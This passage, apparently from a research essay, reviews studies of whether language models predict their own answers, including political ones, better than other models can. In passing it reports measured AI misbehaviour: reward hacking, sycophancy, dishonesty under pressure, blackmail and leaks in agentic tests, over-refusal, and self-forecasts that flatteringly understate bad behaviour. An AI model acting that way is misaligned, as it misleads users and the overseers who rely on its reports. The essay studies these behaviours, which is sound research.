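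Here 1.96 comes from the significance level, 0.84 comes from the power, and 0.5 is the average of the two accuracies. If 15 percent of items are departures, a test needs roughly 650 items in total (97 / 0.15) to include 97 departures. The approximation treats the two sets of forecasts as unrelated. If the forecasters differ on only 30 percent of departure items, a paired test would need about 57 departure items, or 380 items in total.

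Existing political questionnaires are much shorter. With the same share of departures, the Political Compass would provide about 9 departure items, and the 107 proposals in the Swedish writing test about 16. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) used Smartvote, a Swiss voter guide with 75 questions, and 48 Swiss national referendums, which would provide about 11 and 7. *Beyond prompt brittleness* has 1,434 statements, but these are six versions each of 239 different ones. Rewording a question makes the measurement of its answer more reliable but doesn't add a new departure. To get enough departure items, a researcher would probably have to combine voter guides from several countries.

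Departures might also be rarer than 15 percent. On Smartvote, Barmettler found that 19 leading models agreed with each other more than politicians from the same party did, with an average score of 92.3 out of 100 for the models and 88.6 for the politicians. But the scores are based on squared differences, not the percentage of identical answers, so two models that answer "yes" and "rather yes" lose only about 6 points out of 100 on that question.

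### How agreement between models can hide self-knowledge

A model may have special information about itself even when the totals are as close as the 87 and 84 in the example. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) shows why. The researchers studied whether a model has private information about whether it will answer a question correctly. They trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, rather than asking the models for forecasts. One probe used the target model's activity as it processed a question, and another used a different model's activity on the same question. Both were trained to predict whether the target would answer correctly.

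The main experiment used three models of similar size, with three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. On the full sets, the probes that used the target's own activity had no consistent advantage. But pairs of models were usually right or wrong together, on about 80 percent of the factual questions and 75 percent of the mathematics problems. Signs that the other model was about to succeed therefore usually meant that the target would succeed too.

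Ashuach and colleagues then scored the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. The target's own activity now gave better predictions for factual questions in all nine combinations of model and question set, but it still gave no advantage for mathematics. They suggest that success on a factual question depends partly on what a particular model can recall, whereas the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends on its structure, which affects any model.

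The factual advantage was small. In a follow-up that added a larger model, it was between 0.015 and 0.034 on the TriviaQA question set, measured as a difference in the probability that a probe ranks a question the target got right above one it got wrong. Guessing would give a probability of 0.5. Ashuach and colleagues had many more cases for detecting such small differences than a political questionnaire could offer. The original pairs of models disagreed on between 1,588 and 2,320 TriviaQA questions.

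Their method also has lessons for a political test. They trained the probes on all the questions and scored them only on the disagreements. If they had also trained only on the disagreements, a probe could have learned to reverse the other model's signal, predicting that the target would fail wherever the other model would succeed. A cross-trained model that saw only departure items could similarly learn to predict the opposite of its own answer.

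Predictions were much less accurate on the disagreements than on the full sets, which Ashuach and colleagues attribute to greater uncertainty in the models. Political departure items may have the same problem, because the tested model may have no steady answer on some of them and may have gone against the consensus by chance. A researcher could use half of the sampled answers to identify departure items and the other half to score the forecasts, so that fewer accidental departures affect the scores.

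Choosing questions on which the two models differ also puts the cross-predictor at a disadvantage, because any information it has about its own answer now misleads it about the tested model's answer. This can't fully explain the self-prediction advantage on factual questions, since the same selection produced no advantage in mathematics, but it might make that advantage larger. In a political test, the researcher could leave the cross-predictor out of the group that defines the consensus, so that it would share the tested model's unusual answer on some of the departure items.

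These results are a good reason to look at departure items separately, but they are little help in predicting what will happen with political questions. Political answers might depend on the particular model, as factual recall does, or mostly on the question, as mathematical answers do. A successful probe also shows only that the information exists somewhere in a model's activity, and the model might still be unable to use it in a forecast.

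### How much there is to predict

If a model answers exactly as other models do, even perfect self-knowledge can't give it an advantage over the consensus baseline. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of a model's behavior is specific to that model with the formula

model-specific share = 1 − (r_pool / c)².

In a political test, each item would have a rate, such as how often the model picks the redistributive option. The term r_pool is the correlation, across items, between the tested model's measured rates and the other models' average rates. The term c is the noise ceiling, the highest correlation a perfect forecaster could reach given the random error in the measured rates.

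If a model would pick an option 70 percent of the time in the long run, the rate measured from 20 samples will typically be about 10 percentage points too high or too low. To estimate the ceiling, Blandfort and Pawar simulate two rounds of measurement from the rates they observed, correlate them, and repeat this 300 times. The average correlation is called the reliability, and the ceiling is its square root.

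Suppose r_pool is 0.90 and c is 0.95. Then the share is

1 − (0.90 / 0.95)² = 1 − 0.898 ≈ 0.10.

About a tenth of the reliable variation between items is specific to this model. Without the correction for the noise ceiling, the estimate would be 1 − 0.90² = 0.19, because it would include random error.

Blandfort and Pawar's estimates range from about 0.04, for how accurate a model is in different exam subjects, to about 0.97, for which situations lead an airline-booking agent to break company policy. Models tend to find the same subjects hard, so it means little if a model can't predict its own accuracy across subjects better than others can. A similar failure means more for the booking agent. If political answers are as similar across models as Barmettler's scores suggest, political questions may be closer to the exam case.

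The estimate depends on which other models are in the group, and Blandfort and Pawar use it to rank tests rather than as an exact quantity. They also treat it as an upper limit, since a model may have consistent quirks that it could never report.

A correlation also doesn't measure the overall level of the rates, which matters for politics. If a model picks the left-wing option 20 percentage points more often than the other models on every item, its rates still rise and fall exactly as theirs do. So r_pool equals the ceiling and the formula gives a share of zero, even though the model leans further left. A political test should therefore also compare the average forecast with the average measured rate, as Blandfort and Pawar do for other behavior.

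They also leave out cases where a model's rates are too noisy to rank or never vary. GPT-5.5, for instance, never took the harmful action in any of 24 variants of scenarios about blackmail, leaks and letting someone die, so there was no variation to predict. The same rule would exclude a model that always took the left-wing side on every political item, even though its lean would be as strong as possible.

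### What to do with refusals

A model can refuse to answer an item, refuse to forecast its answer, or both. Binder and colleagues dropped items where the object-level answer was a refusal or didn't follow the instructions, since no forecast could then be correct. If the forecast was a refusal or didn't follow the instructions, they counted it as wrong. Most models answered the object-level questions, and specially trained models also made most of the forecasts, so these rules hardly affected the main results. Models without the special training refused to make about half of the forecasts. A typical reply would be that a language model can't predict what it would have said.

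With political items, the first rule could remove many of the most useful cases. Barmettler had to leave Gemini 3.1 Pro out of the main referendum analysis because it refused 98 percent of the questions. A lower refusal rate can also change the result. In the worked example, suppose the model now refuses 20 of the 100 items, including 9 of the 15 departures. The test then has 80 items with only 6 departures, and the consensus baseline rises from 85 percent to 74 out of 80, or 92.5 percent. The model now looks more typical, although none of its remaining answers has changed. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) makes a similar point about tests of social bias, where filtering out refusals before scoring hides any bias in what a model refuses.

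The number of items dropped depends on what counts as a refusal. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tested each model on 38 topics with three different user personas. Llama 4 Maverick refused in 29.8 percent of the conversations in which the user asked directly for its opinion, but it refused all three personas on only 3 topics. Dropping a topic only when every version is refused would remove those 3, while dropping it after any refusal would remove at least 16. The language of the question can matter just as much. Timoneda cites a study in which Google's chatbot refused 90 percent of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19 percent in English.

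Another option is to replace a missing answer with a neutral one. For the voter guide, Barmettler coded unreadable replies as 50 on a scale where the four real answers are worth 0, 25, 75 and 100. The models came out left of the average member of parliament whatever value Barmettler used. But filling in a neutral value would not work in a self-prediction test, because the model would have to forecast an answer that it never gave and that wasn't one of the choices.

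The rule for scoring forecasts could distort the results more. Suppose a model would forecast 87 percent of its answers correctly but refuses half of the requests. If refusals count as wrong, it scores about 44 percent, which is worse than a coin toss. A cross-predictor that answers every request and scores 84 percent would then appear to predict the model far better than the model predicts itself, but the gap would come from the refusals. This is a serious flaw in a test on political questions, because a model trained to deny having political opinions may refuse exactly these forecasts.

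Dropping the refused forecasts also has a problem, because a model could then improve its score by answering only when the forecast is easy. Binder and colleagues chose their rule to guard against such selective refusal, though they hadn't seen any. A fairer approach is to report how many forecasts the model made and compare its score with the cross-predictor's on those items only. Trying other settings may also reduce refusals, since Blandfort and Pawar found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused one kind of forecast outright with reasoning off but made it with reasoning on.

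A researcher can also count refusal as an answer, as Timoneda does when measuring political behavior. The model then predicts whether it will choose the redistributive option, choose the other option, or decline to answer. A model that predicts it would decline to discuss abortion, and then does so, has predicted its behavior correctly without revealing a political leaning. Its predictions must still be more accurate than always guessing its most common answer. If a model declines 90 percent of political questions, always predicting a refusal would be 90 percent accurate.

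## Whether a model predicts its own answers better than another model can

Most research on this question goes back to a 2024 experiment by Binder and colleagues. Kadavath et al. (2022) had already tested whether models could predict which questions they would answer correctly, and had compared self-prediction with prediction by another model. Binder and colleagues describe those results as mixed but generally positive. But whether an answer is correct depends on the facts as well as on the model, so Binder and colleagues tested only predictions of what the model would say, as a political test would.

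### The 2024 experiment

Each model trained on about 30,000 examples from six kinds of task: completing Wikipedia sentences, continuing lists of countries and colors, answering science questions, and making choices about money and power. The test used six other kinds of task, including story sentences, lists of animals and choices about short-term gain, so a model could not succeed by memorizing its training examples. The properties to predict stayed the same, so a model that had practiced predicting the second letter of the next country in a list, for instance, had to predict the second letter of the next animal.

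Without this training, the models predicted their own answers poorly. GPT-4o was right 32.6 percent of the time, barely better than always guessing its most common answer, and the other models didn't beat that guess. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 49.4 percent and that of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, from 26.4 to 48.5 percent. Many of the questions have far more than two possible answers, so these scores are better than they look.

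Each model then competed with an outsider that had trained on the same examples of its behavior:

| Model to predict | Accuracy of its own forecasts | Accuracy of the outsider's forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

GPT-4o is more capable than Llama, yet it was 17 points worse at predicting Llama's answers than Llama was. GPT-4 also predicted its own answers much better than GPT-4o could. The exception was GPT-3.5, the weakest of the four models, which predicted its own answers only 0.8 points better than other models did.

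Binder and colleagues tested whether more examples would help GPT-4o predict Llama's behavior. Its accuracy was 30.8 percent with 1,000 examples, 35.2 percent with 10,000 and 35.1 percent with 30,000, so it stopped improving while still well below Llama's accuracy in predicting itself. The last figure is a few points above the 31.8 percent in the main comparison, which used the same number of examples, so Llama's lead may be closer to 13 points than 17.

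They also tested calibration, which is how closely the forecast probabilities match how often the model gives each answer. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60 percent of the time, "bear" 30 percent and "bat" 10 percent. A perfectly calibrated forecast of the second letter would give "a" a probability of 70 percent and "e" 30 percent. Binder and colleagues sampled answers and forecasts 20 times for each of 1,000 prompts, grouped the possible answers by how often the model gave them, and averaged the gaps between the actual and forecast probabilities. For Llama's animal names, the average gap was 23.0 percentage points before training and 8.7 after Llama had trained on its own behavior. GPT-4o, trained on the same examples, had a gap of 21.3.

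This is in one respect better evidence than the accuracy scores. The training examples contained only Llama's most probable answers, so neither forecaster could learn from them how often Llama would give a different answer. Llama must have got that information from somewhere else.

The wording of the training prompts may have made the outsiders' predictions less accurate. The prompts addressed the forecaster as "you" even when the answers came from a different model, so GPT-4o had to learn that "you" would answer as Llama does. Binder and colleagues expected tens of thousands of examples to overcome this, and some early experiments supported that expectation. A political test could avoid the problem by naming the model being predicted in the outsider's prompts.

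### Simulating an answer

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model might predict its own answer through self-simulation, without first writing the answer out. Suppose the model has to give the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount". Early in its internal processing, it would work out that it would say "Fuji". It would then take the second letter of that word and output "u". Binder and colleagues did not look inside the models to check this.

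Their other results fit the idea, though. After training, GPT-4o correctly predicted the first word of its answer 61.6 percent of the time, the second word 15.1 percent and the third word 8.6 percent. A model produces one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so to predict the third word it would have to simulate several steps at once. The same difficulty could explain why most models failed with movie reviews and story characters.

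Self-simulation would also work on departure items, since it would not rely on what the model had read about typical assistants. But to find out that it leans left, the model would have to simulate its answers to many questions and add them up.

Binder and colleagues found no advantage for self-prediction when they asked models how easily a user could sway them. In one test, Llama saw an exam question and its own answer, then predicted whether it would change that answer if the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Guessing would be right half the time. Llama's predictions were right 74.5 percent of the time after training, and GPT-4o's predictions about Llama were right 76.5 percent. The models also had no advantage in predicting whether a user's stated opinion would influence them.

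So both models learned something about when Llama gives way, but Llama had no extra information about it. Perhaps difficult questions make almost any model give way, in which case the question itself provides most of the relevant information. Llama's lack of an advantage matters for politics because a user's views can change a model's answers, as happened with GPT and abortion in Timoneda's conversations. A model might predict its answer to a plain question about abortion better than another model could, but have no advantage in predicting what it would tell a conservative who objects.

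### Choices about money, power and survival

The task closest to a political questionnaire is what Binder and colleagues call "ethical stance". The models were trained to predict whether they would choose the option that brings more wealth or power, such as secretly monitoring employees to raise productivity. They were then tested on other kinds of choices, such as whether to cut corners on quality to improve this quarter's profits, or whether to save yourself in a disaster or risk your life for others.

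Training improved self-prediction on these new choices from 78.0 to 86.8 percent for GPT-4o and from 60.4 to 72.7 percent for Llama. This suggests that practice on one kind of value judgment can help with another, which is encouraging for anyone planning a political test. But each choice has only two options, and a model that nearly always refuses to cut corners is easy to predict. Binder and colleagues' chart shows the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer, but they don't give the number.

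They also show the outsiders' accuracy on this task only as bars without numbers. In general, they report that self-prediction was more accurate for most tasks and properties, except with GPT-3.5. For calibration they do give numbers. These are the average errors on the ethical-stance task, in percentage points:

| Forecaster | Predicting GPT-4o | Predicting Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.9 | 19.5 |
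| Llama 70B | 42.4 | 25.3 |

GPT-4o predicted its own answers far better than Llama did, but it also predicted Llama's answers better than Llama did. Training had not improved Llama's calibration on its own choices, since the error before training was 24.8. Llama had become better at predicting which option it would choose, but not at estimating how often it would choose it. That would be a problem in a political test, where the strength of a lean depends on how often the model chooses each option.

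The whole pattern is hard to explain by GPT-4o's forecasting skill alone, without special access to one's own choices. Each model makes one self-prediction and one cross-prediction, and is the target of one prediction of each kind, so differences in forecasting skill and in how hard each model is to predict should roughly cancel out in the averages. The average error is (6.9 + 25.3) / 2 = 16.1 for self-prediction and (42.4 + 19.5) / 2 ≈ 31.0 for cross-prediction. This gives self-prediction an advantage of about 15 points if skill and difficulty simply add together, but it is hard to tell whether they do with only two models.

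### Controlling for similarity

GPT-4o and Llama come from different developers and differ in many ways, so Lindsey's objection about similarity applies to them. Llama might have beaten GPT-4o only because GPT-4o's answers were a poor guide to Llama's. If so, a model closely related to Llama might have done just as well.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested this in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, using 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. Some were nearly identical, built in the same way but starting from different random numbers. Others were the pre-trained and instruction-tuned versions of the same model, or different sizes from the same family. None had special training in self-prediction.

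One experiment was about grammar. For a pair of sentences that differ in one small respect, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", the researchers calculated which one the model was more likely to produce:

direct score = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2).

If a model gives the correct sentence 20 times the probability of the incorrect one, its direct score is ln 20 ≈ 3.0. The researchers then asked the model which sentence was better English, 1 or 2, and calculated a stated score in the same way from the probabilities of those two replies. They averaged the stated score over both orders of the sentences.

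If a model has privileged access to its own sense of grammar, its stated scores should match its own direct scores better than they match a twin's. Song and colleagues tested this on the 294 sentence pairs on which the models disagreed enough to make the comparison useful. Stated scores correlated only weakly with direct scores, never above 0.25, even within one model. A model's stated scores correlated no more strongly with its own direct scores than with its twin's. The correlation was significantly lower only between unrelated models, by about 0.03. Once the researchers controlled for how similar two models' direct scores were, a model's stated scores matched its own direct scores slightly less well than expected.

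They got the same result when the models had to choose the more likely next word in Wikipedia articles, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words. Most of the models judged grammar well, and larger ones were close to perfect on the ordinary texts, so the result isn't just due to models misunderstanding the questions.

This seriously challenges the idea that self-access develops by itself in ordinary training. It does less damage to the 2024 result, because the two studies compare different things. Binder and colleagues compared a model's forecast with its reply to a question, while Song and colleagues compared its reply with the probability that it would write a certain sentence. A political version of the second test would ask a model whether it agrees that the rich pay too much tax, then check how likely it is to write "The rich are too highly taxed" when no question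 comes first. People also sometimes write sentences they wouldn't endorse, in a novel for example, and a model has learned from many such sentences.

The temperature study, also led by Song, is less informative about politics. Song and colleagues found no advantage for models judging their own temperature, but no model did better than guessing, so the comparison can't show much about which models have more information.

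More fundamentally, temperature is a poor comparison because the software applies it after the model has calculated the probabilities of possible next tokens, so the setting never enters the model's calculations. A political lean results from those calculations, so a model that can't detect its temperature might still be able to predict its answer to a tax question.

### Moral dilemmas without special training

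Two studies from 2026 did find an advantage in models that had not been trained to predict themselves. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a set of tests called Introspect-Bench and ran it on models including GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash. A model had to predict a particular word of its own answer, recognize which prompt had produced a text it wrote, guess a secret word from its own clues, and predict its choices in 196 ethical dilemmas. Across all the tasks combined, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021).

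The dilemmas are the part most relevant to politics. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash write 750 of them, one for every combination of six moral conflicts (such as justice against mercy), five relationships, five settings and five complications. One setting was civic and legal life, which included voting, jury duty and protest. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kimi K2 and Grok 4.1 Fast then each estimated how likely they were to choose each option, and the researchers kept only the 196 dilemmas on which these estimates differed enough. This filter is similar to looking for departure items.

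For each dilemma, the researchers recorded three things:

- the model's average choice over ten attempts in which it reasoned step by step
- its prediction, made without reasoning, of what it would choose after reasoning
- its "gut" choice, also made without reasoning

They compared these using KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If p is the probability of each option after reasoning and q is the forecast,

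KL(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p / q).

A value of 0 means the two are identical. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model chooses option A 80 percent of the time after reasoning, forecasts 70 percent, and splits its gut choice evenly between the two options. The forecast is much closer to the reasoned answers than the gut choice is, with a divergence of 0.8 ln(0.8/0.7) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) ≈ 0.03, compared with 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.19 for the gut choice.

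Naphade and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-5.2, which means the model wasn't just presenting its immediate answer as a forecast. They conclude that models have hidden access to their long-term behavior. However, they did not compare GPT-5.2's forecasts with another model's forecasts of GPT-5.2. A well-informed outsider might also guess how careful reasoning tends to change a first reaction.

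When the researchers looked inside a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, they found another possible explanation. The model spread its attention more widely over the text of the dilemma when it had to forecast its choice than when it simply chose. The researchers think this broadens the model's analysis of the dilemma, as step-by-step reasoning would. If so, the forecast may be better because the model considered the problem more thoroughly, not because it used information about itself.

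The overall advantage also calls for some caution, because the researchers did not control for similarity between models and the p-value covers all the tasks together. Their results table has a row labeled "self introspection", with a score of 68.7 percent on the dilemmas, higher than nine of the ten models listed, but 39.1 percent on recognizing prompts, lower than eight of them. The researchers don't explain how this row relates to the others, but it may mean that the advantage is larger for moral choices than for some other tasks.

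### Explanations as evidence of self-knowledge

A model could also reveal what it knows about itself through its explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 models cases to judge, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and asked them to explain their answers. Five other models then tried to predict each model's answer to a slightly different case, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation provided:

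normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80 to 86 percent, for example, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20 = 30 percent.

To test for privileged access, they replaced the model's explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations were more helpful in all five families tested:

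| Model family | Gain from own explanations | Gain from another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The differences are consistent but small. If an observer can already predict 70 of 100 answers, three extra points of normalized gain amount to about one more correct prediction. A reasoning model may also draw on its written reasoning when it explains itself, which would give it an advantage without any introspection. The Gemma models, which don't reason before answering, had the smallest lead. Since every replacement explanation came from a different model family, these results don't show whether another model from the same family could have explained the answer equally well.

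Explanations helped least with moral choices. The gain was 42.8 percent for a set of diabetes cases but only 6.0 percent for dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. In one of these, GPT-5.2 chose to let the car continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation cited a preference for not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, although its explanation implied that it would let the car continue straight again.

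Something similar might happen in politics. A model might explain a one-sided answer by a neutral principle, such as respect for individual freedom, then ignore the principle when it favors the other side. Mayne and colleagues never asked the model to predict its choice in that second kind of case, so their result doesn't show that it would fail to. Still, the result is a reason to ask models to predict particular answers as well as explain their political principles.

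### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

*Would this change your answer?* combines parts of both approaches. An AI agent looks for odd behavior in a model's replies, then edits the prompt to find out what causes it. For instance, Gemma 3 27B described the output of a short piece of code incorrectly in 26 of 30 replies. When the agent changed the names "max" and "min" in the code to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 replies.

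The researchers used thousands of such experiments to train models to answer questions like "If the parameters were renamed, would your description change?" The correct answer was yes if the edit had changed how often the behavior occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and no if the change was 15 points or less. Training made the models considerably better at this, even on kinds of prompts they hadn't trained on. But it gave the two small models in the cross-prediction test no advantage in predicting themselves.

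A researcher could ask the same kind of question about politics, such as "If the user hadn't mentioned going to church, would your answer about abortion change?" Correct answers would help users notice when the model was adapting to them. But this evidence suggests that another model could learn to provide the same information, so a correct answer wouldn't be a sign of privileged access.

### Why the results differ

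| Experiment | What the forecaster had to predict or report | Training in this task | Advantage for the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues, main tasks | A property of a short answer | Yes | About 13 to 17 points for GPT-4o and Llama |
| Binder and colleagues, "Are you sure?" | Whether an objection would change an answer | Yes | None |
| Song and colleagues, grammar and next words | Which sentence or word it finds more probable | No | None |
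| Song and colleagues, temperature | A setting outside the model | No | None |
| Naphade and colleagues | Words, prompts, clues and moral choices | No | Present on average |
| Mayne and colleagues | The reasons for an answer | No | 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalized gain |
| *Would this change your answer?* | Whether an edited prompt would change behavior | Yes | None |

Training is only part of the explanation. Binder and colleagues found little sign of self-prediction without it, but the untrained models in Introspect-Bench had an advantage, while the trained models in *Would this change your answer?* did not. Most of the models in Introspect-Bench are newer than those in the 2024 experiment, so they may be able to do without training what GPT-4o could do only after it.

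The type of forecast seems to matter more. The model's advantage was clearest when the forecaster saw only a question and predicted a short answer, which the model may be able to simulate in a way the outsider can't. In the "Are you sure?" test and in *Would this change your answer?*, both forecasters saw what the model had already said and judged how a change would affect it. That text already contained much of the evidence, and a general understanding of how models react to prompts may have provided the rest. The study of explanations fits this pattern fairly well, because the outsider also knew the model's answer there, and the advantage was small.

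Similarity could still account for some or all of the positive results. Only the study of grammar and next words compared a model with a near twin, and it found no advantage for the model predicting itself. A user who just wants to know how an assistant would answer can ignore this, but it matters for the suppressed-knowledge reading, on which a model has information about itself. If a twin can make the same forecast by working out its own answer, the model may also just be working out its own answer.

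### What carries over to political answers

No one appears to have published a cross-prediction test on a political questionnaire, or on one of the standard questionnaires psychologists use to study moral views. The nearest evidence comes from the choices about wealth, power and survival in the 2024 experiment and the dilemmas in Introspect-Bench. Those dilemmas include civic topics, but the researchers don't report results for those topics separately.

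Self-prediction has worked best when the answer is short and depends only on the question, as it does for agree-or-disagree items. The ethical-stance results also suggest that a model could first be trained on other kinds of choices, which would get around the shortage of political questions. On items that models answer differently, a trained model would probably predict its own answers somewhat better than another developer's model could. It is much less clear that it would do better than a nearly identical model.

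However, the advantage might be hard to find with political questionnaires, most of which were not written to divide language models. Even among the 750 dilemmas that Gemini wrote to be difficult, only about a quarter divided the three judges enough to stay in the test. The results also give little reason to expect an advantage in predicting essays, or how an answer would change for a user with different politics.

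Political questions add a difficulty that questions about animals or exam questions don't, because developers often train models to avoid taking sides on political issues. Introspect-Bench told models to "focus on your specific biases and tendencies as an AI model" when forecasting their moral choices. With a question about abortion, the same instruction might produce either a forecast or a claim that the model has no political biases.

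## Whether answers about "you" differ from answers about AI assistants in general

A model that claims to have no political biases may still describe the biases of AI assistants in general. In a September 2026 study, Blandfort and Pawar used this difference as an experimental control. They gave models the same information twice and changed only the subject of the question, asking once about "you" (the first-person question) and once about capable AI agents in general (the generic-subject question). If a model has information about itself that it lacks about other assistants, its answers about "you" should match its own behavior better than its answers about AI agents in general do.

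*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) measures how well models describe their own behavior without such a control. Its scores therefore don't separate internal access from cues in the prompt or general knowledge of how language models behave.

### The tests and the forecasts

Blandfort and Pawar used nine tests:

| Test | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | How often the model gives up a correct exam answer when the user insists on another |
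| Capability | How accurate the model is in different exam subjects |
| Reward hacking | How often it picks a wrong answer because that answer earns more points |
| DiscrimEval | Whether an applicant's age, sex or race changes its decisions on loans, jobs or parole |
| MASK | How often, under pressure, it contradicts what it says when nobody is pressing it |
| Airline policy | How often it breaks company rules for a customer who keeps demanding it |
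| Airline transfer | How often it hands that customer to a human |
| PropensityBench | How often it uses a forbidden tool under pressure |
| Agentic misalignment | How often it resorts to blackmail, leaks secrets or lets someone die |

The study tested nine models from six labs. Three of them, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were frontier models (among the most capable available). Those three each ran both with and without reasoning, for twelve entries in all.

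Each test has several conditions, such as the exam subjects in the sycophancy test. A model might give way to users more often in law than in physics, and the forecaster has to estimate the rate for each subject. The main score is the correlation between the forecast and measured rates. A forecaster that gives the same number for every condition scores zero, because it hasn't identified where the behavior is more common.

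The study compares fifteen ways of making these forecasts. In the simplest, the model reads a description of a situation and says how many times out of 100 it would act in a certain way. In others it also sees its own measured rates in other conditions, or the exact questions from the test. These are the main results, averaged over models and tests:

| Source of the forecast | Correlation with the model's behavior |
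|---|---|
| Question about "you", with a description | 0.04 |
| Question about AI agents in general, with a description | 0.16 |
| Question about "you", with the exact items | 0.24 |
| Question about AI agents in general, with the exact items | 0.28 |
| Average of other models' answers about themselves, with the exact items | 0.35 |
| Average of other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

Forecasts improved with more information, but not when the question asked about "you" instead of AI assistants in general. With the exact items, the first-person question scored 0.03 lower than the generic one in a paired comparison (95 percent confidence interval −0.10 to +0.03). A first-person advantage of more than a few hundredths is therefore unlikely on average across these tests.

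The 0.35 correlation for other models' answers is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it looks, because it comes from averaging several models' forecasts. Averages usually beat single forecasts, since individual errors partly cancel out. A fairer test compares how well a single model's answers about itself match its own behavior and that of other models. The correlation was 0.27 with its own behavior and only slightly lower, 0.25, with that of other models.

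Using a model's name instead of "you" made no difference either. Six of the models forecast exam accuracy by subject for themselves and for each of the other five. The correlation between forecasts and results averaged 0.16 when a model forecast its own results and 0.15 when it forecast another's. The other five models all predicted Llama 3.3 70B's results better than it did itself, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.50 compared with its 0.07.

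Reading its own record didn't help a model more than it helped an outside analyst, either. Claude Sonnet 4, serving as the analyst, saw each model's past rates and predicted the remaining ones with a correlation of 0.28, while the models reached 0.19 from their own records. A newspaper article about a model's political lean is also a kind of record, so a model that has read it may know no more about itself than any other reader does.

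### The effect of the word "you"

In the original prompts, the description of the situation addressed the model as "you" even when the final question was about AI agents in general, so the model might have simulated its own answer and attributed it to them. Blandfort and Pawar therefore rewrote the descriptions in the third person, keeping the same facts in the same order. Changing the subject of the final question between "you" and AI agents in general then made a difference of 0.01 with a description and −0.01 with the exact items, and neither difference was significant.

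The answers did change, though. With the exact items and the original wording, models forecast exactly zero for "you" and a higher number for AI agents in general on 27 percent of items. The reverse happened on 3 percent. A model often stated a policy, such as "I would not", and answered zero when asked about "you", but estimated a frequency when asked about a typical assistant. For example, it reasoned that such systems give a lot of weight to a user's confidence.

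To test whether this change reflected self-knowledge, the researchers subtracted each model's generic answer from its first-person answer. They then correlated the difference with how far the model's behavior departed from the average of the other models. If the change reflected self-knowledge, a model that gives in more than most assistants in law should give a higher answer about "you" than about assistants in general for that field. The correlations ranged from −0.03 to +0.05, and none differed reliably from zero.

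First-person forecasts made with the exact items had small positive correlations with behavior on two other tests, 0.15 on DiscrimEval and 0.21 on sycophancy, after removing what the other models' behavior predicted. DiscrimEval is arguably the closest of the nine to politics, since it measures whether a model favors some groups over others. But first-person and generic questions both scored 0.26 on it, so the extra signal may come from reading the items carefully rather than from self-knowledge. The sycophancy result wasn't among the claims the researchers registered in advance.

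The first-person question also did better on the two airline tests, by about 0.20 on each. This lead was probably noise, because each correlation used only seven conditions and the lead was absent in the data used to choose the settings. If it was real, it could be a sign of self-knowledge, since airline policy is where models differ most from each other.

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, also found that models' self-reports poorly predicted their behavior. The questionnaire covered habits specific to language models, such as refusing too readily or adding unrequested disclaimers. Self-reports had an average correlation of 0.09 with human ratings of what the models wrote. Verbosity was a partial exception, at 0.40.

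One reason may be that a model has few sources of information about itself. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) points out that a model's pre-training text can't include its own behavior, because the model doesn't exist yet. The text does include plenty about other AI systems. According to what Anthropic calls the persona selection model, pre-training teaches a language model to simulate many characters, including real and fictional AIs, and later training refines one of them into the assistant. If that is right, an assistant's description of itself might start out as a description of that character.

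### The flattering shift

Asking about "you" produced more flattering forecasts than asking about AI agents in general, but not more accurate ones. On the six tests where a high rate means bad behavior, forecasts about "you" were 15 percentage points lower when the model had only a description of the test and 9 points lower when it had the exact items. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they were 7 and 2 points higher, respectively. On DiscrimEval, the two kinds of forecast were almost the same, perhaps because neither a high nor a low score is obviously more flattering.

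The shift usually made the forecasts less accurate, since models already tended to understate bad behavior. Reward hacking was an exception, where the more flattering forecasts about "you" were closer to the truth. With only a description, these were 2 points too low on average, while forecasts about AI agents in general were 31 points too high. The researchers did this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is more exploratory than the main comparison.

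Frontier models didn't clearly do better than smaller ones. Their self-reports scored 0.02 higher on the four tests suitable for comparing the two groups, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to +0.17. The researchers had planned to rule out an improvement of 0.05 or more, but couldn't. Across the twelve entries, exam accuracy and the quality of self-reports had a correlation of 0.48, which is not significant with so few entries (p ≈ 0.12) but would be substantial if it held in a larger group. It is therefore too early to conclude that more capable models don't give better self-reports.

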